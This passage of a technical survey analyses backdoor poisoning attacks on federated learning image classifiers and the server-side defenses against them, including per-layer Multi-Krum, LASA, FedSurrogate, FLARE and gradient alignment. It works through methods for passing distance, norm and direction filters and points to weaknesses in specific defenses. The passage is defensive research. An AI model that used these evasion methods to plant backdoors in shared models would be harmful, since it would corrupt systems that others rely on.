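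Neurotoxin uses a single round to predict honest clients' updates. In *PerDoor* (Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2022), the attacker first watches the global model over many rounds, then chooses parameters that varied little across those rounds and contribute less than the average parameter in their layer to correct answers on clean data. The attacker measures this contribution with the average gradient of the correct class's score.

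The formula keeps the sign of that gradient. A parameter with a large negative gradient therefore counts as unimportant, even though raising that parameter would hurt the main task.

PerDoor isn't sparse either. At the setting Alam and colleagues preferred, it selected 4,012,994 of the 9,756,426 parameters in VGG-11, or 41%. Stricter settings would have left 186,504 parameters (2%) or 13,580 (0.1%), but Alam and colleagues warn that too few parameters may not produce a working backdoor.

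In the 5,000 rounds after the attacker left, PerDoor's backdoor accuracy averaged 10.5 times that of an ordinary backdoor planted in a single round and 6.4 times that of one the attacker had reinforced repeatedly. These ratios compare average accuracy, not lifespan, so they don't show that PerDoor outlasts Neurotoxin.

The comparison also varied both the trigger and the choice of parameters. The ordinary backdoors used a fixed cross as the trigger, while PerDoor used adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed for each image to make the current model misclassify it. Such images can fool even a model that has no backdoor. When Alam and colleagues used the perturbations without restricting the parameters, the backdoors still lasted reasonably well, though less well than PerDoor's. The choice of parameters therefore seems to explain only part of PerDoor's durability.

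The backdoor also survived Krum and FoolsGold, but the attacker knew which defense the server was using, and all the experiments used IID CIFAR-10 data. The results don't show how well PerDoor would work against FLAME or on non-IID data.

### Splitting the change between two sets of coordinates

The hybrid sparse attack in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) also targets individual coordinates, but it aims to ruin the model's accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. It shows how much an attacker can change a few coordinates and still pass a distance check.

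The malicious clients start from the average honest update and shift each coordinate away from it, in units of the standard deviation among honest clients at that coordinate:

malicious update = honest average − (z₁ outside the mask, z₂ inside it) × standard deviation

The mask covers a small set of sensitive coordinates. The attacker finds them with a pruning algorithm, which is normally used to identify the weights essential to a network, and adds biases and normalization layers to the mask. This is nearly the reverse of Neurotoxin, which targets coordinates that honest clients rarely update.

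Özfatura and colleagues motivated the design with tests of an older attack that shifts all coordinates equally. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, Multi-Krum accepted every malicious update at a shift of one standard deviation and rejected every one at 1.5. The hybrid attack uses a shift of 1.5 inside the mask, and its formula gives about 0.25 elsewhere for this number of clients. If the mask covers 0.5% of the coordinates, the average squared shift is about 0.07 times the honest variance. A uniform shift of about 0.27 standard deviations would produce the same average, and that is far below the 1.5 at which Multi-Krum rejected the older attack.

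In the worst cases, the attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, to 15.5% with IID data and 9.2% with non-IID data. A backdoor attacker could divide its changes in the same way, but it would have to keep the main task working and find a mask that carries the backdoor. These experiments tested neither requirement.

### Newer attacks

*STAIN-FL* (2026) combines gradient masks with contextual triggers in federated surveillance systems and varies the mask ratio. Its main finding is that these backdoors are dangerous more because they are hard to detect and persist for a long time than because of their peak success. Persistence depended on thresholds rather than changing smoothly with the mask ratio. After the attack ended, how much the backdoor's success rate fluctuated depended on the server's aggregation rule and hardly at all on the attack's settings. A backdoor could also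 remain active at a steady success rate, so a stable rate after an attack doesn't mean that honest training has removed the backdoor.

Outside federated learning, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) presents an attack that changes a few columns of the weight matrices in a classifier's fully connected layers, then adds random noise to those columns to hide the change. Detecting the change is provably at least as hard as sparse PCA, a well-known statistical problem. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has received the same kind of noise. A federated server compares a client's update with those of other clients, which contain no such noise, so the noise that hides the backdoor in a finished model could expose the attacker.

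## Defenses that inspect each layer

Checks on the whole update let an attacker offset a poisoned layer with clean ones. Checking each layer separately prevents this, because each poisoned layer then has to look ordinary by itself.

Several defenses inspect each layer. LEGATO (2021) weights each layer separately before averaging. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (2023) presents its method as the first to look for outliers layer by layer.

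### Multi-Krum on every layer

Zhuang and colleagues applied Multi-Krum to each layer separately to test whether this would stop their layer-wise poisoning attack. For each layer, the server scores each of the ten clients' copies by its distance to the others, then averages the copies with the lowest scores. The table compares this with ordinary Multi-Krum under the same attack on CIFAR-10. All values are percentages.

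| Network | Data | Backdoor success, whole update | Backdoor success, layer by layer | Accuracy, whole update | Accuracy, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | IID | 95.2 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| VGG19 | IID | 94.4 | 94.8 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Non-IID | 90.1 | 52.4 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| VGG19 | Non-IID | 75.9 | 64.3 | 69.3 | 69.8 |

The finer check helped most on ResNet-18 with non-IID data, but even there the backdoor worked on half of the triggered images. The check made no difference on VGG19 with IID data.

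The comparison isn't quite fair to the layer-wise version. Ordinary Multi-Krum kept four of ten updates, while the layer-wise version, as Zhuang and colleagues describe it, keeps all but f copies of each layer, or eight of ten at their setting of f = 2. If two honest clients' copies of a layer are more unusual than the attacker's, the filter drops those two and keeps the poisoned one. A filter that kept fewer copies might have done better.

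Zhuang and colleagues attribute the failure to the critical convolutional layers, which barely deviate from those of honest clients, although the final layer does deviate. This is plausible because half of the attacker's training images are clean, so much of the change in a poisoned layer is what an honest client would also produce.

In the ten-layer example, two honest copies of a layer have a cosine of 0.3 and a squared distance of 1.4. If poisoning lowers the attacker's cosine with honest clients to 0.25, the squared distance rises to 1.5 and the attacker's Krum score with six neighbors is 9.0, compared with 8.4 for a typical honest client. An honest client with a cosine of 0.2 scores 9.6, so the filter would drop that client before the attacker.

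Removing the final layer isn't enough either, because the attack still works without some of its critical layers, and the attacker can blend a conspicuous layer with the clean average. A layer-wise distance check therefore limits how strongly an attacker can poison each layer in one round, but an attacker who participates in every round may still succeed within that limit.

### LASA

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, replaced distances between clients with two simple measurements of each layer. Their defense, LASA, works as follows:

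1. The server keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values in each client's update and sets the rest to zero. By default it removes 30% of the entries.
2. For every layer, it computes the norm and the sign balance of each client's copy.
3. It converts both measurements into scores that show how far the client is from the median.
4. It averages the copies whose two scores both fall within fixed limits, and drops the others. A client that loses one layer can still contribute the rest.

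The sign balance of a layer is

balance = ½ × (1 + sum of signs / number of nonzero entries)

where each positive entry counts as +1 and each negative entry as −1. If 600 of 1,000 nonzero entries are positive, the balance is ½ × (1 + 200/1,000) = 0.6, so the formula simply gives the share of positive entries. The score for either measurement x is

score of client i = (xᵢ − median of x) / standard deviation of x

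The default limit for both scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 1, or one standard deviation on either side of the median. Because the standard deviation varies by layer, the server doesn't need a separate limit for each one.

Unlike the median, the standard deviation is sensitive to outliers, which matters when a careful attacker keeps its norm close to the honest ones. Suppose nine honest clients' copies of a layer have norms from 0.92 to 1.08 in steps of 0.02. If the attacker's copy has norm 3, the standard deviation is about 0.6, so the filter drops the attacker's copy and keeps all nine honest ones. If the attacker's copy has norm 1, the standard deviation is only about 0.05, so the filter keeps the attacker's copy and drops four honest ones.

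Neither the norm nor the sign balance depends on which coordinates moved. In a layer with equal numbers of positive and negative entries, an attacker could reverse every sign without changing either measurement. Real layers may be less evenly balanced, in which case reversing every sign would change the balance. LASA kept 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack that flips the signs of whole updates, compared with 82.1% for plain averaging.

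In tests by Xu and colleagues with IID CIFAR-10 data and a quarter of the clients malicious, the model's accuracy averaged 88.6% over eight attacks with LASA, compared with 71.0% with Multi-Krum. But all eight attacks are designed to reduce accuracy. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a backdoor, so LASA's ability to stop one is unknown.

The accompanying proof doesn't fill this gap. It bounds the expected squared distance between the server's result and the average honest update. When the server keeps every entry, the bound is

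2 × (1 + f / (n − 2f)) × (2ν + ζ + 2M² + 2C²)

for n clients, f of them malicious. Here ν measures the noise in honest training, ζ measures how much clients' data differ, and M and C limit the norms of malicious and honest updates. The bound is always at least 4C². A server that ignored every client and returned an update of zero would be off by at most C², so the guarantee is too loose to rule out a backdoor, which may need only a small change.

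### FedSurrogate

FedSurrogate first looks for the layers in which clients disagree, then uses those layers to identify suspicious clients. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes the average cosine distance between all pairs of clients in each layer and selects the five layers with the highest averages.
2. It clusters the clients by their cosine distances over those five layers together. Members of the largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients, become trusted, and the others become suspects.
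3. It gives every client an alignment score, averages this with the client's scores from earlier rounds, and uses the result to move some clients between the two groups.
4. It repairs each remaining suspect's model by replacing the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client.
5. It averages the models with weight 1 for trusted clients, 0.7 for rescued suspects and 0.3 for repaired models.

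The alignment score covers a fixed set of middle and deep layers, so that scores from different rounds are comparable. For client j it is

alignment = cosine of (wⱼ − w*) and g*

where wⱼ is the client's weights in those layers, w* is the average of all clients' weights, and g* is the average update. The server rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 in each round.

The published description of *FedSurrogate* contradicts itself. According to the paper, honest clients have high scores and attackers have low ones, but its rules demote trusted clients with unusually high scores and rescue suspects with low scores.

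The rules may work anyway because a client that moves further than average in the average direction gets a high score. All clients start from the same global model, so wⱼ − w* equals client j's update minus the average update. The attackers' extra training passes in these experiments probably gave them longer updates and higher scores. An attacker who trained no longer than honest clients might be harder to find.

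The table gives FedSurrogate's own results on ResNet-18 with non-IID data, in percent. Four of the 20 clients were malicious.

| Attack | Success, CIFAR-10 | Malicious caught, CIFAR-10 | Honest flagged, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-100 | Malicious caught, CIFAR-100 | Honest flagged, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain square | 1.6 | 99.8 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 99.3 | 5.9 |
| DBA | 1.7 | 99.5 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 2.3 |
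| Neurotoxin | 2.1 | 99.0 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 98.8 | 7.9 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 1.1 | 95.5 | 16.4 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 1.8 |
| Cosine similarity attack | 1.3 | 99.8 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 2.8 |
| Critical layer attack | 2.5 | 99.8 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 1.2 |

FedSurrogate designs the last two attacks to target its own defense. The cosine similarity attack trains a poisoned model while keeping each layer's update close in direction to a clean one. The critical layer attack then copies only the four most similar layers into a clean model. These layers are the easiest to hide but may not be the ones that carry the backdoor, so this attack might have been weak even without any defense.

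The layer-wise poisoning result matters more because this attack defeated layer-wise Multi-Krum. FedSurrogate held the attack's success rate to about 1% on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it missed 4.5% of the malicious updates, or about 18 over 100 rounds, apparently too few to maintain the backdoor. It also wrongly flagged 16.4% of honest clients, or between two and three of the 16 per round. Main-task accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 87.9% with the plain square trigger.

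This is encouraging, but the attack may not have been at full strength. The paper doesn't report any run of the attack without a defense. Its description of the attack also omits the averaging of clean models and the rehearsal against the server's filter, both of which helped the original attack get past filters. If the tests left out these steps, FedSurrogate faced a much easier attack than layer-wise Multi-Krum did.

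The false-positive rates are also less certain than they appear in the table. In a CIFAR-10 experiment that varied the cutoff for clearing suspected clients, FedSurrogate flagged 3.7% of honest clients at its default setting, but the main results give 9.1% for what appears to be the same setup.

FedSurrogate also needs to recognize returning clients, because it averages each client's scores over many rounds. All 20 clients took part in every round of the main experiments. In a network of millions of phones, most clients would return too rarely to build a history, and LASA's threat model rules out tracking clients at all. Even with full participation, the plain backdoor's success rate against FedSurrogate rose from 15% when 40% of clients were malicious to 75% when 45% were.

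### Disagreement can come from honest data

FedSurrogate chooses layers on the assumption that poisoning makes clients disagree, but most pairs of clients contain no attacker. With 16 honest and four malicious clients, 120 of the 190 pairs contain only honest clients, 64 mix the two groups, and six contain only attackers. The table applies the disagreement score to the ten-layer example, assuming that attackers resemble each other as much as honest clients do.

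| Layer | Average cosine distance | Relative to an ordinary layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean layer | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Attackers reverse the layer | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| Attackers lower their cosine with honest clients to 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| Clean layer in which all clients have a cosine of 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.36 |

A clean layer can therefore rank above a completely reversed one if honest clients differ more in the clean layer. The subtly poisoned layer, which is similar to the convolutional layers that got past Multi-Krum, scores barely above the ordinary level. The signal also weakens as attackers become rarer. With one attacker among ten clients, the reversed layer's relative score falls from 1.29 to 1.17.

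The server selects five layers in every round, even when there is no attack. With non-IID data, the final layer is a likely choice even then, because clients with different classes push the class scores in different directions. *FedSurrogate* notes that the first clustering flags many honest clients on such data, which is why the alignment step follows it.

Selecting five layers is even less selective on the small network used for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. That network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, so the selection covers most of it if weights and biases count separately, and all of it if they don't. The good results on those datasets are therefore little evidence about whether choosing layers helps.

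An evaluator could check what the disagreement score measures by running the defense with no attackers, recording which layers it selects, and comparing them with the layers that layer substitution analysis finds during an attack. FedSurrogate's experiments include neither the run without attackers nor the layer comparison. Their accuracy baseline is a server with no attackers and no defense.

### Watching only the last layer

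Some defenses avoid choosing which layers to inspect by always inspecting the last one. *FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) inspects clients' "ultimate gradients", meaning their changes to the final layer, and flags clients by how similar these changes are.

The final layer is a reasonable place to look because it has one row of weights for each class (128 weights per row in the small Fashion-MNIST network). Training the model to label triggered images as class 5 strengthens the connection between the trigger's features and that class's row. But an honest client with many images of class 5 also changes that row more than other clients do.

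On non-IID data, this ambiguity led FedGrad to reject many honest clients. In *FedSurrogate*'s tests on CIFAR-10, FedGrad kept attack success below 1% for both the plain square and DBA, but it rejected 72% of honest clients under the plain square and 54% under DBA. Main-task accuracy fell from 90% without a defense to 81% and 82%, respectively. *FedSurrogate* proposes a competing method, so its tests may not have used the most favorable configuration for FedGrad.

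DeepSight, introduced by Rieger and colleagues in 2022, uses the last layer to estimate what kind of data each client trained on. It combines two main signals. Normalized update energies measure the share of a client's last-layer change that goes to each output class. Division differences divide the client model's outputs by the global model's outputs on the same random inputs. Clients with similar training data should give similar values, so the server can cluster them and look for groups whose data seems suspiciously uniform.

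DeepSight uses random inputs, so the server doesn't have to collect clean data, but processing them adds computation. *Venomancer* (2024), which tested an attack with almost invisible triggers, ran DeepSight with three random seeds and 20,000 inputs per seed.

Division differences can reveal more than the last layer's weights because they are computed from the model's outputs, which depend on the entire network. If a poisoned convolutional layer makes the model favor the target class on random inputs, division differences may reveal it even when the last layer is clean. Update energies and FedGrad would both miss such an attack. An attacker has reason to try it, since some backdoors don't need a poisoned last layer.

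### Comparing what layers compute

A server with some test inputs can compare layers by their activations instead of their weights. It runs the same inputs through every client's model and records a layer's outputs, called its representation. A poisoned layer could produce unusual activations even if its weights are almost normal.

One common comparison is centered kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold two models' activations for the same inputs, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero, then

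CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 when both models arrange the inputs in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 when the arrangements are unrelated.

The server's inputs usually contain no trigger, and a backdoored model is supposed to behave normally on clean inputs, so the comparison can detect only side effects of the poisoned training. Layer-wise poisoning reduces those side effects by leaving most of the network clean.

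FLARE evidently detects changes spread across the network much better than changes confined to a few layers. Zhuang and colleagues tested it on three networks, with ten clean examples per class on the server. With IID data, FLARE held the success rate of the plain square-trigger attack below 4% on all three. The layer-wise attack succeeded 69% of the time on VGG19 and 88% on the other two. FLARE also stopped the attack that penalizes distance over the whole model at every setting tested on ResNet-18.

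An attacker can also target the comparison itself. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, show that malicious clients can increase their CKA similarity to honest clients, which makes the two groups harder to separate. Their defense, FeRA, therefore looks for clients whose models' representations vary unusually little. They argue that this low variation arises because a backdoor has to work reliably over many rounds.

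FeRA runs 64 examples through each client's model and applies two filters. One flags clients that combine low variation with unusual alignment and high similarity to other clients, and the other flags clients whose updates are unusually large. Across six datasets and nine attacks, Obioma and colleagues report an average backdoor success rate of about 1.7%, with main-task accuracy within 1.5% of the accuracy reached without an attack.

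Attackers who average several clean models produce updates unusually close to the honest average. Treating such closeness as suspicious could help a server defend against them. The attackers could respond by using a single clean model, but existing filters would then accept their updates less often.

### False alarms add up

Testing more layers makes the server more likely to flag an honest client by mistake. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of honest clients in each layer. If the tests are independent, an honest client passes all 20 layers of a network with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the server flags about 64% of honest clients in at least one layer.

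| Layers tested | Honest clients flagged at least once, at 5% per layer | Rate per layer needed to flag only 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% |
| 62 | 96% | 0.08% |

The last row corresponds to the 62 layers of ResNet-18.

In practice, test results are correlated across layers. A client with unusual photographs may stand out in many layers at once, which brings the share of flagged clients closer to 5%. But most false alarms then fall on the same clients, and the model may miss out on data that only they hold.

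The server could lower the false-positive rate for each layer, but it has little data for setting such a strict threshold. A rate of 0.26% means flagging about one honest copy in 390, and a round with ten clients provides only ten copies of each layer. Collecting copies over many rounds helps only to a limited extent, because honest updates change as training progresses. The rate cannot go that low for a filter that always drops the most extreme copy. If all ten clients are honest, the filter drops 10% of the honest copies, however similar they are.

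Requiring several alarms before rejecting a client would also reduce false positives. With 20 independent tests at 5%, only 1.6% of honest clients trigger four or more alarms. But an attacker who poisons one layer may trigger only one alarm, which is also the average for an honest client. Counting alarms across layers therefore has the same weakness as checking the whole update, where many normal layers hide an abnormal one.

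FedSurrogate clusters clients on five layers together instead of testing each layer separately. This limits false alarms, but larger layers in the group can again outweigh one with a small norm.

### Dropping a client or dropping a layer

After an alarm, the server can reject the client's entire update or only the flagged layer. Rejecting the entire update after any alarm discards many honest updates when there are many layers. In the 20-layer example, the server loses 64% of its honest updates. If it drops only the flagged layers, as LASA does, it loses 5% of the honest layers.

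Dropping only the flagged layers gives weaker protection than rejecting the client's whole update. Suppose an attacker poisons three layers and the server detects each one half the time, independently. Rejecting the update after any alarm blocks it 87.5% of the time. Dropping only flagged layers removes all three poisoned layers 12.5% of the time, and on average 1.5 get through. This favors redundant backdoors, which need only some of their poisoned layers to survive.

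Dropping layers can also produce a global model in which neighboring layers come from different groups of clients. The evidence on whether this harms the main task is mixed. Without an attack, LASA reached 89.0% accuracy on IID CIFAR-10, slightly below the 89.7% for plain averaging. Layer-wise Multi-Krum was two to three points less accurate than ordinary Multi-Krum on ResNet-18, even though it apparently kept twice as many copies of each layer, but the two performed almost equally on VGG19.

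FedSurrogate judges each client as a whole but replaces only five of a suspected client's layers, then gives the repaired model a weight of 0.3. If four of 20 models are repaired and the other 16 have full weight, each repaired model contributes 1.7% of the average instead of 5%. The lower weight limits the effect of any poison outside the five replaced layers, which still enters the global model.

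## Attacks that keep every layer within the honest range

Checks on single layers flag layers that stand out. An attacker can respond by poisoning every layer while limiting how far each one moves. Yang and colleagues presented such an attack, called layer-wise gradient alignment, at ICCV 2025. Despite its name, the method adjusts the length of each layer's update, not its direction.

### Setting a limit for each layer

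The attacker takes its limits from the last global update, which it computes by subtracting the previous global model from the current one. Most of the clients behind that update are honest, so its norm in each layer roughly shows how far honest training moves that layer. The malicious client then does the following:

1. It trains for one pass over its poisoned data.
2. It compares each layer of its update with the same layer of the last global update, and shrinks any layer that is longer.
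3. It resumes training from the shrunken version and repeats both steps until it has finished all its passes.

The scaling factor for layer l is

scale(l) = min(1, ‖last global update in layer l‖ / ‖malicious update in layer l‖)

This adds four lines to an ordinary backdoor attack. The attacker doesn't need honest clients' updates, knowledge of the defense or help from other malicious clients. But it needs two consecutive global models, which a client may not have if the server selects it only occasionally.

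The table gives an example with three layers and invented norms. The last column shows the result if the attacker instead multiplies the whole update by a single factor, here 0.67, to match the norm of the whole global update.

| Layer | Last global update | Malicious update | Scale | After scaling by layer | After one scale for all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
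| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Whole update | 2.02 | 3.01 | | 2.02 | 2.02 |

Both methods give almost the same total length, but the single factor shrinks layer B by a third, although it was already within its limit, and leaves layer C above its limit. If the backdoor depends on layer B, shrinking that layer weakens the backdoor and barely reduces the total length. Yang and colleagues chose separate factors because the ratio of malicious to honest norms varied from layer to layer in VGG19.

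Shrinking a layer doesn't change its direction or signs, but the next pass starts from the shrunken model, so training can adapt to the limits. Shrinking after every batch instead of every pass reduced backdoor success from 96% to 80% on CIFAR-100 with no defense.

### Why shorter layers pass distance checks

In the earlier ten-layer example, each honest layer has norm 1 and any two honest clients have a cosine of 0.3. Averaging ten such clients gives each layer a norm of about 0.61, so the attacker's layers are shorter than those of honest clients.

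This helps the attacker against distance checks. If its layer has norm 0.61 and cosine c with an honest client's layer, the squared distance between them is

0.61² + 1 − 2 × 0.61 × c = 1.37 − 1.22c

The squared distance between two honest clients is 1.4. The attacker's layer could therefore be perpendicular to every honest client's layer (c = 0) and still be slightly closer to them than they are to each other. Applying Multi-Krum to each layer separately wouldn't help, because the numbers are the same in every layer.

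Like earlier attacks, this one works only if honest clients' updates point in different directions. If those updates were nearly parallel, a perpendicular layer would stand out at once.

The defense can also loosen the limits. FLAME adds random noise to the global model, so the last global update that the attacker computes by subtraction includes that noise and is usually longer.

### Results against eight defenses

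Yang and colleagues used the same setup as in their tests of the plain square. The table compares gradient alignment with their rerun of the layer-wise poisoning attack. The figures are backdoor success rates on non-IID data, in percent, averaged over the last ten of 300 rounds.

| Defense | VGG19, CIFAR-10: layer-wise poisoning | VGG19, CIFAR-10: gradient alignment | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: layer-wise poisoning | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: gradient alignment | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100: layer-wise poisoning | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100: gradient alignment |
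|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 97.2 | 61.9 | 96.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 76.4 | 96.0 | 92.4 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 94.4 |
| FLTrust | 96.6 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 87.5 | 98.5 |
| FLAME | 78.9 | 97.5 | 89.7 | 97.5 | 72.9 | 99.9 |
| MultiMetric | 84.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 97.1 |
| DnC | 93.6 | 96.9 | 94.5 | 97.3 | 63.4 | 98.1 |
| Robust learning rate | 91.6 | 97.4 | 89.4 | 98.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 |
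| FLARE | 94.1 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| DeepSight | 93.6 | 93.8 | 80.2 | 95.9 | 1.2 | 99.7 |

The backdoor's success rate was at least 90% under all eight defenses. Main-task accuracy didn't reveal the attack either, since it was never more than two points below that of an unattacked model trained under the same defense.

The advantage over layer-wise poisoning is small in most of the CIFAR-10 tests and large on CIFAR-100. The abstract's figure of up to 54.76% improvement matches the relative gain under DnC on CIFAR-100, from 63.4% to 98.1%, which is 34.7 percentage points.

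Much of the CIFAR-100 gap arises because layer-wise poisoning produces a weaker backdoor, not because filters reject its updates. With no defense at all, it reached only 62%, compared with almost 100% for the plain square. FLAME accepted 99% of the updates from layer-wise poisoning and 97% of those from gradient alignment, but the backdoor success rate was 73% for layer-wise poisoning and 99.9% for gradient alignment. Yang and colleagues argue that layer-wise poisoning weakens the backdoor by discarding what the other layers learned about it, and these figures support that.

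Layer-wise poisoning was the stealthier attack against Multi-Krum, which accepted it in 63% to 91% of rounds, compared with 56% to 83% for gradient alignment. Gradient alignment still succeeded on VGG19, where its backdoor worked 96% of the time even though Multi-Krum rejected almost half of the malicious updates.

Against the plain square, DnC accepted 1% of malicious updates and at least 97% of honest ones. Under gradient alignment, it accepted 99% of malicious updates and only 72% to 79% of honest ones. It still removed about two clients per round, but they were almost always honest.

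The backdoor sometimes worked better with a filter than without one, because a filter that accepts the attacker's update and rejects others gives the attacker more weight in the average. On CIFAR-100, FLAME kept about six updates per round, so an accepted attacker supplied about a sixth of the average instead of a tenth.

Gradient alignment can also help other attacks. Yang and colleagues combined it with IBA and Cerp, two attacks that optimize the trigger. This raised IBA's success rate under FLAME from 3% to 98% and Cerp's from 30% to 99.6%. A vision transformer was no more resistant than the convolutional networks, with attack success rates of at least 94% under seven defenses.

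Their results on Tiny ImageNet, a larger image dataset, are less useful for comparing attacks. With IID data, six of the seven figures for layer-wise poisoning are identical to those reported for CIFAR-100, which suggests a copying error.

### One scale or many

To test whether the separate limits matter, Yang and colleagues also ran the attack with a single scaling factor for the whole update. The table gives backdoor success in percent. For FLAME, it lists the malicious acceptance rate before backdoor success.

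| Network and data | No defense, one scale | No defense, scale per layer | FLAME, one scale | FLAME, scale per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 96.2 | 90 / 45.8 | 90 / 97.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 97.2 | 89 / 85.3 | 88 / 98.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 96.7 | 95 / 85.9 | 97 / 99.9 |

FLAME accepted 1% of the unscaled malicious updates. Limiting each update's total length raised that to about 90%. Limiting each layer separately raised it almost no further, but did preserve the backdoor. On VGG19, FLAME accepted both versions equally often, but the backdoor's success rate was 46% with one scale for the whole update and 97% with a scale per layer.

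That is the largest gap in the experiment. The gap was 13 or 14 points on ResNet-18 under FLAME, and it ranged from 2 points on CIFAR-100 to 14 on VGG19 under MultiMetric. The benefit of separate limits depends on the network and the defense.

The comparison doesn't show that the last global update is the best source of limits. An attacker could instead train a clean copy and use its layer norms, which would probably allow longer layers. The comparison also doesn't show how much separate limits help against a defense that examines single layers, because FLAME and MultiMetric both compare whole updates. With one scale, some layers can exceed their usual length, as layer C does in the example, so a layer-norm test might distinguish the two versions even though FLAME could not.

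### Attacking less often

Yang and colleagues then tested the attacks against Multi-Krum and FLAME with the attacker taking part only once every two to five rounds. All the attacks weakened as the attacker took part less often. At once every five rounds, gradient alignment still produced a working backdoor, while layer-wise poisoning lost nearly all its effect, especially on CIFAR-100. The plain square failed at every interval.

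Layer-wise poisoning performed worse here than in the 2024 paper, where it still worked on ResNet-18 with one attack every five rounds. Yang and colleagues studied a single attacker without collusion. If their version of the attack had no clean models from other malicious clients to average, that might explain part of the difference.

In another experiment, the server picked clients at random from a population in which as few as 2% were malicious. Gradient alignment again succeeded under Multi-Krum and FLAME. With two malicious clients among 100 and ten selected per round, at least one attacker takes part in about 19% of rounds, so this test is about as demanding as attacking once every five rounds. Neither test covers one attack every ten rounds, where layer-wise poisoning failed in the original experiments.

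### What layer norms can still reveal

A server that rejects only layers with unusually large norms has almost nothing to detect here, because the attacker applies the same kind of limit. A test that also rejects unusually small norms might do better. LASA, the defense of Xu and colleagues, measures how far each layer's norm lies from the median in either direction.

In the earlier example of nine honest clients with norms from 0.92 to 1.08, an attacker's norm of 0.61 would lie about three standard deviations below the median. LASA would drop the attacker's copy and keep all nine honest ones. However, honest norms may vary much more on non-IID data, and LASA predates the attack, so its published tests don't show whether it would stop the attack.

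An attacker who expected such a test could lengthen its layers to the norm of its own clean updates, but that would make them easier to detect by distance. At norm 1, the squared distance to an honest layer is 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine between the two layers, so the attacker needs a cosine of at least 0.3 to be as close as honest clients are to each other. At norm 0.61, a cosine of zero was enough. Combining a two-sided norm test with a distance test on each layer would therefore force the attacker to match honest directions as well as lengths. This conclusion follows from the geometry of the example and needs an experiment before anyone relies on it.

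### Direction, signs and behavior

The cosine between two layers doesn't depend on their lengths, so shrinking a layer cannot hide an unusual direction. In the example, a perpendicular layer has a cosine of 0 with honest layers, which have a cosine of 0.3 with each other. A real attacker would be harder to find because it also trains on clean images and because honest clients' directions vary.

FLTrust checks direction, but only over the whole update. On CIFAR-100 it held the plain square to 20%, while gradient alignment reached 98.5%. FedSurrogate compares directions within selected layers, which is closer to what a defender would need, but its evaluation did not include gradient alignment. The closest attack it tested was cosine similarity, which imitates the direction of clean layers instead of their length.

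FedSurrogate may have a specific weakness here. Its alignment score depends on

(Δⱼ − average update) · average update

over a fixed group of layers. If client j's update is no longer than the average update in those layers, this product cannot be positive. For honest clients it averages about zero when attackers are few. Gradient alignment limits the attacker to the length of the last average, so its score will usually be low. FedSurrogate's published rules clear suspects with low scores, so the server could flag the attacker for its layer directions and then return it to the average with 70% of full weight.

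Scaling also preserves signs, but they haven't been a reliable signal so far. On CIFAR-100, the robust learning rate reduced the plain square's success to 0.05%, but gradient alignment reached 99.97%. The final scaling step alone cannot explain this, since it changes no signs. Repeated shrinking may lead later passes to different solutions, or the smaller entries may have less influence where honest clients disagree.

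*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) introduced AlignIns, which checks the direction of the whole update and the signs of its largest coordinates. In *FedSurrogate*'s tests on non-IID CIFAR-100, AlignIns kept the plain square trigger's success rate below 0.2%. Scaling layers by different amounts can change which coordinates are largest, so gradient alignment could affect even AlignIns. *Hammer and Anvil* outlines a more direct way around AlignIns but leaves testing it to future work. The attacker would train the largest coordinates on clean data and put the backdoor in the others, while limiting their size and direction.

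Tests of model behavior did no better in Yang and colleagues' experiments. FLARE's failure against gradient alignment shows little about such tests in general, because even the plain square attack succeeded against FLARE about 98% of the time. DeepSight's failure on CIFAR-100 is more informative, because DeepSight held layer-wise poisoning to a 1.2% success rate there.

A server can also try to remove the backdoor after averaging. Removal should be easier when malicious updates stay close to honest ones, so *Hammer and Anvil* combines a filter with fine-tuning of the global model on a small clean dataset, such as 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning alone failed when one of 20 clients was an attacker that greatly enlarged its updates, and the backdoor succeeded 87% of the time. Attacks that use gradient alignment can't enlarge their updates this way, so on that reasoning the combination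 should work against them. But in Yang and colleagues' five-round test, the backdoor survived four rounds of honest training between attacks, which is a reason for doubt.

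## Defenses that inspect or restrict single coordinates

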